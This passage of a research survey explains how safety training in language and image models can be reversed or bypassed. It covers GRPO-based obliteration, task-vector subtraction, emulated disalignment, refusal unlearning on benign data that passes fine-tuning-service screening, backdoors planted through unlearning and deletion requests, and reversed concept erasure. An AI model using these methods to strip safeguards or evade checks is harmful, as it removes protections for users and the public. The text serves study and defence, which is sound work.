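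1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. A scorer, often a second model, gives each answer a number.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The weights change so that answers above the average become more likely. Many versions also make the answers below it less likely.

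As a formula, the advantage of an answer with score r is

A = (r − m) / s

where m is the group's average and s its standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four recipes for tomato soup. One scorer gives points for brevity, and another gives points for detail:

| Recipe | Brevity score | Advantage | Detail score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1.34 | 2 | −1.34 |
| B | 6 | +0.45 | 4 | −0.45 |
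| C | 4 | −0.45 | 6 | +0.45 |
| D | 2 | −1.34 | 8 | +1.34 |

With the first scorer the model learns to write recipes like A, and with the second it learns to write recipes like D. Only the scorer has changed, and the formula works the same way whichever recipes score higher. Adding ten points to every score, or doubling them all, would not change the advantages, because they depend only on relative differences within the group. If all four recipes got the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that round.

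Using a new scorer also avoids the problem with maximising a loss that has no upper bound. GRPO moves the model towards the highest-scoring answers in a group the model has just written, and those answers are usually fluent.

### Microsoft's GRP-Obliteration

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used GRPO to remove safety training from 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used a second model to score responses, with compliance with harmful requests scoring higher than refusal. They ran one version on a set of requests and another on a single, fairly mild request that mentioned no violence, illegal activity or explicit content and came without an example answer.

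Each method's combined score is its attack success rate multiplied by the share of the original model's ability that survives. A method that makes a model answer 90% of harmful requests but leaves it with 80% of its former benchmark performance would score 72%. Averaged over the models, GRP-Obliteration scored 81%, or 79% with a single request. Abliteration scored 69%. TwinBreak, which finds and prunes weights tied to safety by comparing harmful prompts with closely matched harmless ones, scored 58%.

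The comparison probably favors the new method slightly. The researchers tuned their own training for each model family, but for abliteration they tested copies that other people had uploaded. TwinBreak's public code did not support five of the 15 models, so its average covers only the other ten. The more robust result is that the score fell by only two points when the training data was reduced to one request.

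Training on the single request raised GPT-OSS-20B's attack success rate from 13% to 93% on Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of questionable requests. The original model answered nothing in 25 of those categories, but after training the rate was at least 60% in every category. Abliteration reached 70% on Sorry-Bench, but neither method was uniformly stronger, even on this model. On the other four safety tests, abliteration did slightly better than single-request training on three, by 2 to 5 points, and much worse on the fourth, with 18% against 46%.

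Training on one request can hardly teach a model the contents of 44 categories. More likely, the model already had the knowledge, and the training weakened some refusal mechanism that the categories share.

In the first, Russinovich and colleagues asked a Gemma model to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after the training. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of the 100 requests got a lower rating. The researchers read this as a change in how the model perceives harm, which would be a deeper change than ablating refusal, since ablation leaves the harm signal mostly intact. But the experiment measured only the model's ratings, and a model trained to comply might also learn to give lower ratings even if its activations still encode the harm.

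In the second experiment, the researchers found a small set of refusal directions in a Gemma model before the training and another set afterwards. Ablating the earlier set from the original model cut its refusals of 42 harmful requests from 100% to 28.6%. Ablating the later set from the same model cut them only to 61.9%. The average angle between the two sets was about 29 degrees, so they overlap but are not identical. The training seems to have shifted the representation of refusal instead of deleting it, though the evidence comes from one model and a small number of requests.

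### The same training on an image generator

Russinovich and colleagues also trained a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 that its developers had fine-tuned for safety. This time ImageGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a picture is, scored the images, and all the training prompts came from the category of sexual content. On new prompts from that category, the share of images that counted as harmful rose from 56% to nearly 90%. Scores for general image quality barely changed.

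ImageGuard also counted the harmful images in the final results. Since the generator had learned to raise ImageGuard's scores, some of the increase may reflect quirks of the classifier, and a second classifier would have been a better check. The "safe" model already produced harmful images more than half the time on these prompts, so there was much less safety to remove than in the language models.

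The effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that refusal in a language model acts like a switch, and turning it off exposes abilities the model already has. An image generator, by contrast, may never have learned some harmful concepts well, and its safety training may have suppressed others separately. Training on one category would then have little effect on the others, which fits Bas and Novak's steering results.

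### What willingness does not measure

The idea of reversing safety training with reinforcement learning predates 2026. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper about defences, found that models trained this way answered more harmful requests than models trained on examples of harmful answers.

An attack success rate is weak evidence of whether the answers would help anyone do harm. OpenAI tried to measure that before it released GPT-OSS by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a hostile user might (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The trained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. It may have been marginally more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.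 They apply to one model in 2025, and a stronger model could produce different results.

Microsoft published its method but not the code. In its summary, Microsoft stresses that safety training reduces harmful output in many real deployments, but that further training can weaken this protection. It advises teams that adapt a model to run safety tests alongside the usual tests of ability. This is sensible advice for a company that might weaken a model's safeguards by accident, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to remove them.

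### Adding and subtracting a whole training run

GRP-Obliteration requires a new training run. Two older methods reuse an existing run by comparing the model before and after it.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, take the weights of a fine-tuned model and subtract the weights it had before. They call the difference a task vector, τ. Anyone can then add a multiple of it to a model with the same architecture:

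new weights = old weights + λτ

Suppose a model has only two weights, (2, 5), and fine-tuning on formal letters changes them to (3, 4.5). The task vector is the difference, (1, −0.5). Adding it to the original weights, with λ = 1, gives the formal model. Subtracting it, with λ = −1, gives (1, 5.5), which is the same distance from the original in the opposite direction. This model should write less formally, though that isn't guaranteed. Steering uses the same arithmetic on activations instead of weights. *WAQS* (2026) groups task arithmetic with ablating the refusal direction because both edit the weights without further training and make the same change whatever the input.

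The researchers used the method to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They first fine-tuned it on toxic internet comments, which made it much worse, and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
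| Toxic vector added | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained to maximise the loss on toxic text | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The last row shows what happens when a loss has no upper bound. The model stopped producing toxic text because it could no longer produce useful text. The task vector avoided this problem. Applied with one sign, it made the model about six times less toxic, and with the other, about twelve times more toxic, while the text stayed fluent in both cases. Because the same vector has both effects, the researchers could not build a way to reduce toxicity without also building a way to increase it.

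The method worked on image classifiers too. Subtracting task vectors from a large version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, lowered its average accuracy from 64.8% to 19.0% on eight tasks, such as recognising cars and traffic signs. Its accuracy on a general test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

Subtraction is less dependable than addition, however. Adding the full vector to the original model always gives the fine-tuned model, which somebody has trained and can test, whereas subtracting it gives weights that no training run produced. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction did not reduce toxicity effectively in Llama-2 7B without harming its other abilities. The toxic vector shared components with vectors from unrelated training, such as training on physics books and Roman novels, so subtracting it also removed useful components.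 Removing the shared components from the vector before subtracting it improved the results.

For safety training, the signs are reversed. If τ is the weight change that made a model safe, subtracting it once from the safe model restores the earlier model. Subtracting it twice moves the weights the same distance beyond the earlier model in the opposite direction, just as ablation removes a component and reflection flips it. Restoring the earlier model is certain to work, but it is pointless if the developer has already published that model. A real reversal has to go beyond the earlier model, to weights that nobody has tested.

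### Exploiting the gap between two models

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reverses safety training without changing any weights. It compares the probabilities that the earlier model and the safety-trained model give to possible next words, then makes the words that safety training made more likely even less likely than they were in the earlier model.

Their derivation starts from a standard description of safety training, as a search for the model that earns the most reward r while paying a penalty for drifting from its base model. The solution has a known form:

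p_safe ∝ p_base × eʳ

Here p_base and p_safe are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, and ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". Rearranging gives r = log(p_safe / p_base), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given request. The gap between the two models therefore reveals the reward behind the training, even if the developer kept it secret. To pursue the opposite of that reward with strength α, replace r with −αr:

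p_reversed ∝ p_base × (p_base / p_safe)^α

The result is exact for whole answers. In practice Zhou and colleagues apply it one word at a time, which is only an approximation.

As a harmless example, suppose a base model opens a letter with "Dear" or "Hi" with equal probability, and training in formal style raises "Dear" to 80%. With α = 1, "Dear" gets a weight of 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.8) = 0.3125 and "Hi" gets 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.2) = 1.25. After rescaling, these are 20% and 80%, so the reversed model prefers "Hi" as strongly as the trained model prefers "Dear". If the training had raised "Dear" to 95%, the reversed model would choose "Hi" 95% of the time. A stronger safety change can therefore give a stronger reversal, because the method moves the base model about as far in the opposite direction as training moved it.

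Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. Two automatic detectors judged the answers to a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. To separate the contribution of safety training, the researchers also ran a version without a safety-trained model, which contrasted the base model under hostile instructions with the same model under friendly ones:

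| Model family | Base model alone | Contrast without a safety-trained model | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

The method doubled the harmfulness of Alpaca and raised that of the other three base models by between 64% and 76%. The paper's summary reports a doubling for base models in general. Part of the increase comes from the contrast alone. Using the safety-trained model added between 5.6 and 10.1 percentage points, and this is the part that supports the paper's subtitle, that safety training "may backfire".

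### Does stronger safety training reverse more strongly?

Zhou and colleagues mixed models from different families, which gives a rough test of this claim. The three safety-trained models below share a vocabulary, so the method can combine each of them with any of the three base models. Told to misbehave, Llama 2 Chat gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, Vicuna 5.5% and Beaver 9.0%, so Llama 2 Chat is the safest. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after reversal, at one fixed strength:

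| Base model | With Llama 2 Chat | With Vicuna | With Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 33.5% | 32.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 | 42.2% | 41.3% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | 46.2% | 42.8% | 47.0% |

The order in the first two rows matches the claim's prediction, though Llama 2 Chat is only slightly ahead of Vicuna. In the third row, however, the least safe partner gave the strongest reversal. Beaver started out as Alpaca, so those two models probably differ less in ways unrelated to safety. The three partners also differ in many ways besides safety, and nine numbers aren't enough to separate the causes.

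A second experiment controlled for this. The researchers trained seven versions of one model on the same data, giving safety more weight in each successive version, and then reversed them all. Over most of the range, as claimed, the safer a model had been, the more harmful it was after reversal. Over that range, the method also produced more harmful answers than training a model directly towards harm, which takes far more computing.

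The pattern did not hold for the most heavily trained versions, where direct training did much better. The reversed models tended to give very short answers, which left little room for harm. Zhou and colleagues suspect that choosing one word at a time is too crude for a change this large. The division in the formula may also contribute, because it boosts any word to which the safe model gives a very low probability, whether dangerous or merely silly. Lowering α helped, which is consistent with the reversal overshooting.

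In *HarmRLVR*, however, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to reverse the safety training of open models, four months before Microsoft's paper, and found a strongly safety-trained model harder to reverse, not easier. The two results are compatible. Emulated disalignment exploits the safety training, so up to a point more training makes it more effective, while GRPO with a new scorer has to overcome that training.

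The methods also differ in the access they require. Task arithmetic and emulated disalignment can reverse safety training only with both the model from before the training and the model from after it. A developer who publishes the safety-trained weights but keeps the base model private therefore withholds one of the two models these methods need. Emulated disalignment also needs each model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, which companies with closed models do not normally reveal. GRP-Obliteration and abliteration need only the safety-trained weights.

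## Unlearning that installs a behaviour while it deletes knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge or abilities and keep the rest. A developer might use it to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses before publishing a model's weights. Some unlearning methods push the model's activations towards a target chosen by whoever runs the training. If that target is a concept direction, the model can lose the knowledge and gain a new behaviour in the same run. Researchers have also used unlearning to target refusal, and have shown that a request to delete training data can expose a behaviour hidden in a model.

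### A loss with two parts

The method that pushes activations towards a target is called representation misdirection. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts its standard form, RMU, among the most widely used unlearning methods. It needs a forget set of texts on the unwanted topic and a retain set of ordinary texts. Training then minimises

loss = ‖a′(forget) − t‖² + α‖a′(retain) − a(retain)‖²

Here a is the activation that the original model computes for a text, a′ is the activation in the model under training, t is the target, and α sets the weight of the second part. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences. The first part moves the activations for unwanted material towards the target, and the second keeps the activations for everything else close to their original values.

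Suppose a developer wants a toy model to forget chess and keep cookery. A chess text has the activation (4, 1), and the target is (−8, 6). The first part of the loss is the squared distance between them, which starts at 12² + 5² = 169 and falls as the activation approaches the target. The second part penalises any change in a recipe's activation, so it starts at zero. Once the activations for chess texts are near (−8, 6), the later layers receive values unlike any the original model computed for chess, and the model answers chess questions incorrectly.

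*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both the method and the usual test for it. The test, WMDP, uses four-option multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Guessing scores 25%. The first version of the method pushed the model's activations on the forget set in a meaningful direction. The researchers computed this direction by taking the activation for a prompt that described the model as a novice in a hazardous field and subtracting the activation for one that described it as an expert. In Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the paper warned that a badly specified direction might "degrade the model in unintended ways".

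RMU uses a random vector instead. According to Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, its developers thought that unlearning might work by making the activations larger, whatever their direction. Any long enough vector should then drown the original signal. A random one is also unlikely to mean anything. Dang and colleagues prove that a random direction has a cosine similarity above ε with a given concept direction, in either sense, with a probability of at most

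2 × exp(−(d − 1)ε² / 2)

where d is the number of axes in activation space. With 4,096 axes, the chance of a similarity above 0.05 is at most about 1.2%.

The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. With one fixed vector, Zephyr's WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, but with a new vector at every step it fell only to 53.1%. The squared error across many conflicting targets is smallest at their average, and pushes in random directions almost cancel out.

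### Replacing the random target with a concept

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objected that a random target gives no control over meaning, and replaced it with a constructed one to make forgetting more selective. Dang and colleagues asked what else a meaningful target would do to the model. They used a trained classifier's weights as the unit direction r and tried two targets:

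- addition: t = a + c·r
- ablation: t = a − c·r(r·a)

Adding the sentiment direction (0.6, 0.8) with c = 10 would move the chess text from (4, 1) to (10, 9). This would raise its component along that direction from 3.2 to 13.2, so the model could no longer process the chess content properly and would represent strong enthusiasm instead.

The name "ablation" is a little misleading, because the researchers used values of c well above 2, the point at which a concept flips. They therefore trained the model against the concept, which is a stronger change than removing it.

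Their main experiment on Zephyr-7B used a truthfulness direction. MC1 is the version of TruthfulQA in which the model picks the one correct answer from several options:

| Training target | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4% | 58.4% | 39.0% |
| Random direction added | 25.6% | 55.9% | 38.4% |
| Truthfulness direction added | 28.2% | 54.9% | 44.9% |
| Random direction ablated | 50.2% | 57.7% | 38.6% |
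| Truthfulness direction ablated | 32.9% | 52.0% | 26.1% |

Adding the truthfulness direction removed hazardous knowledge almost as well as adding a random one, and it also improved truthfulness. Ablating the direction removed somewhat less knowledge and made the model much less truthful. The direction came from TruthfulQA questions, so the changes may partly reflect that benchmark rather than truthfulness in general. Steering along the same direction at run time also changed the truthfulness scores but did not selectively remove the hazardous knowledge, so getting both effects together required training.

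The same procedure worked for other concepts. With a direction for French, 51% of Zephyr's text continuations contained French, up from 22%. A direction for positive sentiment made the model label 44.9% of negative film reviews as positive, up from 13.3%. Reversing the sign of that direction made it label 26.5% of positive reviews as negative, up from 4.3%.

Another direction represented the task of naming a country's capital. Given a country and no instructions, the original Zephyr named the capital 24.6% of the time, and the unlearned model 69.0%. When the target was instead the task of naming the language a person speaks, accuracy on capitals fell to 0.7%, which contradicts Dang and colleagues' description of unrelated tasks as unaffected. Random targets can also cause harm. One left another model, Mistral-7B, answering neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of positive reviews.

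For refusal, the researchers computed a direction from harmful and harmless instructions. They added it and tested the models on harmless requests, then ablated it and tested them on harmful ones:

| Training target | Test requests | Refused by Zephyr-7B | Refused by Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harmless | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| Random direction added | Harmless | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Refusal direction added | Harmless | 37.5% | 100.0% |
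| None | Harmful | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Random direction ablated | Harmful | 82.7% | 98.1% |
| Refusal direction ablated | Harmful | 49.0% | 1.9% |

These figures come from counting stock refusal phrases, so some of Llama's answers without those phrases may have been nonsense, especially as its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 55.1%. Ablating refusal was also a poor way to unlearn, since Llama still scored 38.4% on WMDP. Zephyr's combined score was 36.8%, but it scored 48.3% on biology, down from 63.9% for the original model, so it kept about 60% of its above-chance accuracy on those questions.

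### What the unlearning tests miss

The usual evaluation of an unlearned model checks that WMDP accuracy is close to 25% and MMLU accuracy is close to the original. With a random target, Llama-3-8B scored 34.0% on WMDP and 62.7% on MMLU. With the refusal direction added, it scored 31.8% and 62.5%. By these measures the second model is as good as the first or slightly better, although it refused every harmless request it was tested on. WMDP and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, and the standard scoring only compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, so a model can do well without writing an answer.

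Users of that Llama model would soon notice the problem, but a loss of truthfulness or a bias towards positive judgements would be harder to spot. Models unlearned with a concept target also tended to write more grammatical answers about the forgotten topic than those unlearned with a random target, so there is less gibberish to alert a user.

The second part of the loss doesn't prevent such side effects, because it covers only texts like those in the retain set. Dang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, which look little like requests to a chatbot. All inputs pass through the same weights, so a change meant for virology papers can also shift the activations of questions that neither set covers. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single word from the forget set in an otherwise ordinary question can make an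 unlearned model misbehave. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, though here the behaviour is unintended.

Low accuracy is also weak evidence of how a model responds to questions about what it has forgotten. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked a model unlearned with RMU about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn over heart risks, and it invented a description. They also gave models a multiple-choice option meaning "I don't know", which some chose often, and then replaced it with "I like the weather in California". A model that had chosen "I don't know" because it lacked the knowledge should not have chosen the replacement. Models unlearned by another method, which trains directly against the unwanted answers, had largely been responding to the option's position. When the researchers shuffled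 the options, these models' preference for it fell towards chance.

Gu and colleagues chose a meaningful target for RMU, training a model towards a refusal direction on the forgotten topics so that it would output an admission of ignorance instead of an invented answer. The model kept refusing through a follow-up question nearly twice as often as models trained with the next-best method.

Anyone who runs the unlearning can choose the target, including the developer, a contractor or someone who modifies an open-weight model and uploads the result. The finished weights carry no label identifying the target. Dang and colleagues recommend documenting and reviewing the forget set, the retain set and the target, which would help with an honest developer but not with a dishonest uploader. They tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and caution that the results don't show that every concept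 can be controlled this way.

An attacker can also install a behaviour by poisoning part of the forget set. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes language models that appear to have forgotten the targeted material after such an attack but reproduce it when a trigger is present.

The hazardous knowledge may also survive. In a recovery attack on the Zephyr models, Dang and colleagues ablated the direction that separated the unlearned model's activations from the original's. Biology accuracy returned to between 62.5% and 63.8% for all four added targets they tested, almost the original 63.9%. The attack needs both models' weights. The recovery suggests that the training had mostly blocked access to the knowledge, as the researchers acknowledge.

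### Training a model to forget refusal

*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats refusal as the behaviour to unlearn. The researchers modified 1,000 everyday questions and answers from a public training set and fine-tuned chat models on them. None of the examples contained a harmful request or answer. The method exploits the narrow, formulaic way in which models refuse. Unlike representation misdirection, it has no retain set, because the researchers were not trying to preserve the models' other abilities.

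They tested 13 open-weight models, with 0.6 billion to about 70 billion parameters, and three closed models. A second model judged whether each response to a harmful request was safe. The table gives the share of safe responses on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, for four of the open-weight models. The middle column is a control that used the same training data without the modification:

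| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Refusal unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4% | 88.5% | 33.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.8% | 78.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% | 76.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 67.3% | 46.5% |

The method clearly adds to the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, but the amount varies. It accounts for most of the drop in safety in Llama-3.1-8B and less than a third of the drop in Qwen2.5-32B. On Sorry-Bench, ordinary fine-tuning did more damage to a smaller Qwen model, leaving 35.7% of its responses safe, compared with 47.7% after refusal unlearning. Guo and colleagues also tested a meaningless modification in place of their own, and it weakened safety less.

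Their explanation for why harmless examples are enough starts from an assumption about activations. They suppose that an activation splits into a part due to the refusal pattern, with weight ρ, and a part due to the request, with weight 1 − ρ. One training step on a harmless request then changes the activations for harmless and harmful requests by amounts that differ by at most

K(1 − ρ)

where they treat K as a constant. If ρ is close to 1, the request hardly matters, so training that weakens refusal on cookery questions weakens it on dangerous ones too. This makes the result plausible, but it covers only a single step and depends on the assumed split.

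The researchers trained the closed models through the companies' fine-tuning services, so they did not need the weights. Such services commonly screen uploaded data for harmful content, and these examples contain none. This time the researchers used the full set of about 52,000 examples. The share of safe responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AdvBench fell from 99.6% to 54.0%. The researchers compared the model only before and after training, so ordinary fine-tuning may explain part of the fall.

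The training also damaged other abilities. GPT-OSS got much worse at writing database queries, while the Gemma 2 models changed little. Losses were larger in mathematics. Giving models up to ten examples in the prompt, without training, had no effect on safety.

### Deletion requests that expose hidden poison

Unlearning also has a meaning in privacy law. Laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people require a company to delete their data, and regulators have indicated that this right may extend to models trained on that data. The most thorough way to comply is to retrain the model from scratch without the deleted records.

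*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) showed how someone could abuse deletion requests. An attacker contributes poison examples, which teach the model a mistake, and camouflage examples, which cancel the effect so that the trained model behaves normally. Later the attacker asks the company to delete the camouflage. When the company retrains the model on the remaining data, the mistake appears.

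In the simplest version, a poison picture and its oppositely labelled copy cancel exactly. Suppose a classifier gives each picture x a score f(x), the label y is +1 for animals and −1 for machines, and the loss on a picture is −y·f(x). A poison picture labelled +1 contributes −f(x), and a copy labelled −1 contributes +f(x). The sum is zero whatever the weights are, so training on both copies has the same effect as training on neither. Deleting the second copy leaves −f(x), and training then raises the picture's score.

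This works only with two classes and that loss, and anyone checking the data would notice the contradictory labels. The researchers' main method therefore keeps every label correct and changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The changes to the camouflage pictures steer training back towards the right answer for one chosen picture.

Di and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with poison and camouflage each equal to 0.6% of the clean data. Where the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time in four kinds of neural network and about 30% in two others. Overall accuracy barely changed. On larger photographs, the poison worked in only 25% to 50% of trials, even though the altered pictures made up about 13% of the training data. These rates are rough because they ran only three to ten trials per setting. A low success rate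 is also limited reassurance, because an attacker can test versions privately and submit only one that worked.

That attack requires a lot of access. The attacker must be able to add training data, request its deletion and compute how training examples would change a model like the victim's, for instance by having the training data. Knowing the model's design helps, but the attack also worked on designs other than the one the researchers used to prepare it.

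Later work reduced the requirements and extended the idea to backdoors. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker needs only their own data and the right to request its deletion, with no access to the company's model. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues note that some earlier attacks used wrong labels, and that one with correct labels required deleting records the attacker had never submitted, which a careful company would refuse to do. Their version keeps the labels correct and deletes only the attacker's own records, and they tested it on two image datasets. *BadFU* (2025) applies the idea to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves. *UBA-ORL* (2026) applies it to systems that learn from recorded actions and rewards, and assumes that a way to request deletion exists.

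Testing the model before the deletion won't reveal the problem, because the camouflage is still working. Tests repeated after retraining would catch the change only if they happened to include the chosen picture or the trigger. Defences against the underlying poison look more promising. Di and colleagues note that other researchers found some after the first version of *Hidden Poison* appeared, and that these may also work against the camouflaged attack.

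None of these papers reports a case outside experiments. Di and colleagues describe a hypothetical social media company whose filter suddenly lets through a damaging picture of a politician just before an election. The scenario depends on the company retraining its filter in response to a deletion request, and retraining large models is slow and expensive.

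## Concept erasure in image generators, run with the opposite sign

At each step of generating an image, a model such as Stable Diffusion calculates how the prompt changes the result. One influential family of methods erases a concept by training the model to move against that change, and training it to move further along the change strengthens the concept instead. Stable Diffusion models are open-weight, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that researchers designed and tested most erasure methods on early versions of them.

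### How guidance turns noise into a picture

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise to existing pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it until a picture emerges. The same prompt gives a different picture for each starting noise.

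At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. A technique called guidance then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = ε(x) + α[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here x is the half-finished picture, c is the prompt, ε(x) is the noise predicted without the prompt, and ε(x, c) is the noise predicted with it. At α = 1 the result is ε(x, c). Users normally set α higher to make the picture match the prompt more closely.

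Suppose each of a toy model's predictions is a pair of numbers. Without a prompt it predicts (1, 2), and with the prompt "in the style of Van Gogh" it predicts (3, 3). The difference is (2, 1), and with α = 3 the guided prediction is (7, 5).

### Subtracting a style

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy so that its prediction for the unwanted concept approaches

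ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The frozen copy computes everything in this target. The bracket is the same one that guidance uses, now with a minus sign, and η sets the strength of the erasure. In the toy model, the options are:

| Training target for "Van Gogh" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure, η = 1 | (1, 2) − (2, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Opposite sign, strength 1 | (1, 2) + (2, 1) | (3, 3) |
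| Opposite sign, strength 3 | (1, 2) + 3 × (2, 1) | (7, 5) |

Changing only the sign has no effect, because the original model already predicts (3, 3), so the strength must also be greater than 1. At strength 3, the trained model's prediction for "Van Gogh" differs from its unprompted prediction by (6, 3) instead of (2, 1), so ordinary guidance pushes three times as far towards the style as before.

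Gandikota and colleagues derive ESD's training target by dividing the probability of each picture x by P(c|x)^η, where P(c|x) is the model's implicit estimate of the probability that x shows the concept c. With the opposite sign, training multiplies by that factor instead, so if the concept is Van Gogh's style, the pictures most like his gain the most.

ESD needs only the name of the concept, not example pictures, because the frozen copy of the model provides the training targets. The reversed training also needs only the name, whereas GRP-Obliteration needed a classifier to score images. But like steering, reversed training can only exaggerate what the model has already learned.

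To test erasure, the researchers showed 13 people five real works by an artist and one further image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Other real works by the artist averaged 3.85, and Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists. After ESD, the imitations averaged 1.12. Whole objects were harder to remove cleanly. Erasing "church", for example, sometimes removed the crosses but left the building. An image classifier's accuracy on ten erased objects fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on the objects that were supposed to remain also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

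*Haste Makes Waste?* reports that many later methods reuse ESD's training target. *Obliviate* (2026) extends negative guidance to autoregressive image generators, which build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. There too, stronger guidance generally removed more of the concept but lowered image quality more.

### Add-ons that move an attribute either way

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, turned the erasure formula into a control that works in both directions. For an age slider, the training target is

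ε(x, person) + η[ε(x, old person) − ε(x, young person)]

The result is a small add-on, a low-rank adapter (LoRA), that leaves the original weights unchanged. As with a task vector, the user chooses a multiple, α, of the adapter to add to those weights. A larger α makes people look older and a negative α makes them look younger, with no further training. The slider paper credits an intermediate step to Tingrui Zhou, an independent researcher and one of its co-authors, who had built a low-rank version of ESD that let users adjust the strength of the erasure. An eraser in this form should be reversible just by making α negative.

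How well the negative direction works depends on the concept. Across 15 sliders, those for concepts with a natural opposite, such as expensive and cheap, moved images about equally far in both directions. Sliders for concepts that are hard to negate, such as wearing glasses, had a limited negative range.

The sliders were fairly precise in the positive direction. The age slider changed how well pictures matched the intended description by 3.93 points, compared with 1.10 for an earlier editing method, and altered the rest of the picture less. It still changed some people's apparent race or gender. The researchers reduced a score for these unwanted changes from 0.36 to 0.10 by training on many pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair named the same race, so race cancelled out of the difference between them.

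Other sliders improved pictures in general. Human raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 ordinary pictures but in 22% of 150 made with a "fix hands" slider. In about 80% of comparisons, most raters found pictures made with a "repair" slider more realistic. Moving that slider the wrong way added distortions but improved a standard automatic score for image quality.

The paper presents sliders as tools for artists and does not discuss misuse. Its limitations section covers only unwanted changes to other attributes and a loss of editing strength. Users can combine sliders, and the researchers applied up to 50 at once.

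Later projects reduced the storage or training that such controls need. *Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts* (Sridhar, 2024) replaced the low-rank adapter, which takes up at least 8,922 kilobytes, with a learned prompt word that takes up 3. *FreeSliders* (2025) needs no training and also works on audio and video. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes an adapter that turns the lights in a scene on or off, depending on the sign with which it is applied.

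### Reversed training on an erased model

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Liu and Zhang tested this claim in *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) by training erased models with the sign reversed. Their training target starts from a broader concept, such as a building when the erased concept is a church, and adds the guidance difference instead of subtracting it. They also tried DreamBooth, a common way to teach a generator a new subject from a few pictures.

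They erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and, separately, with UCE, which edits the weights directly. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the objects:

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

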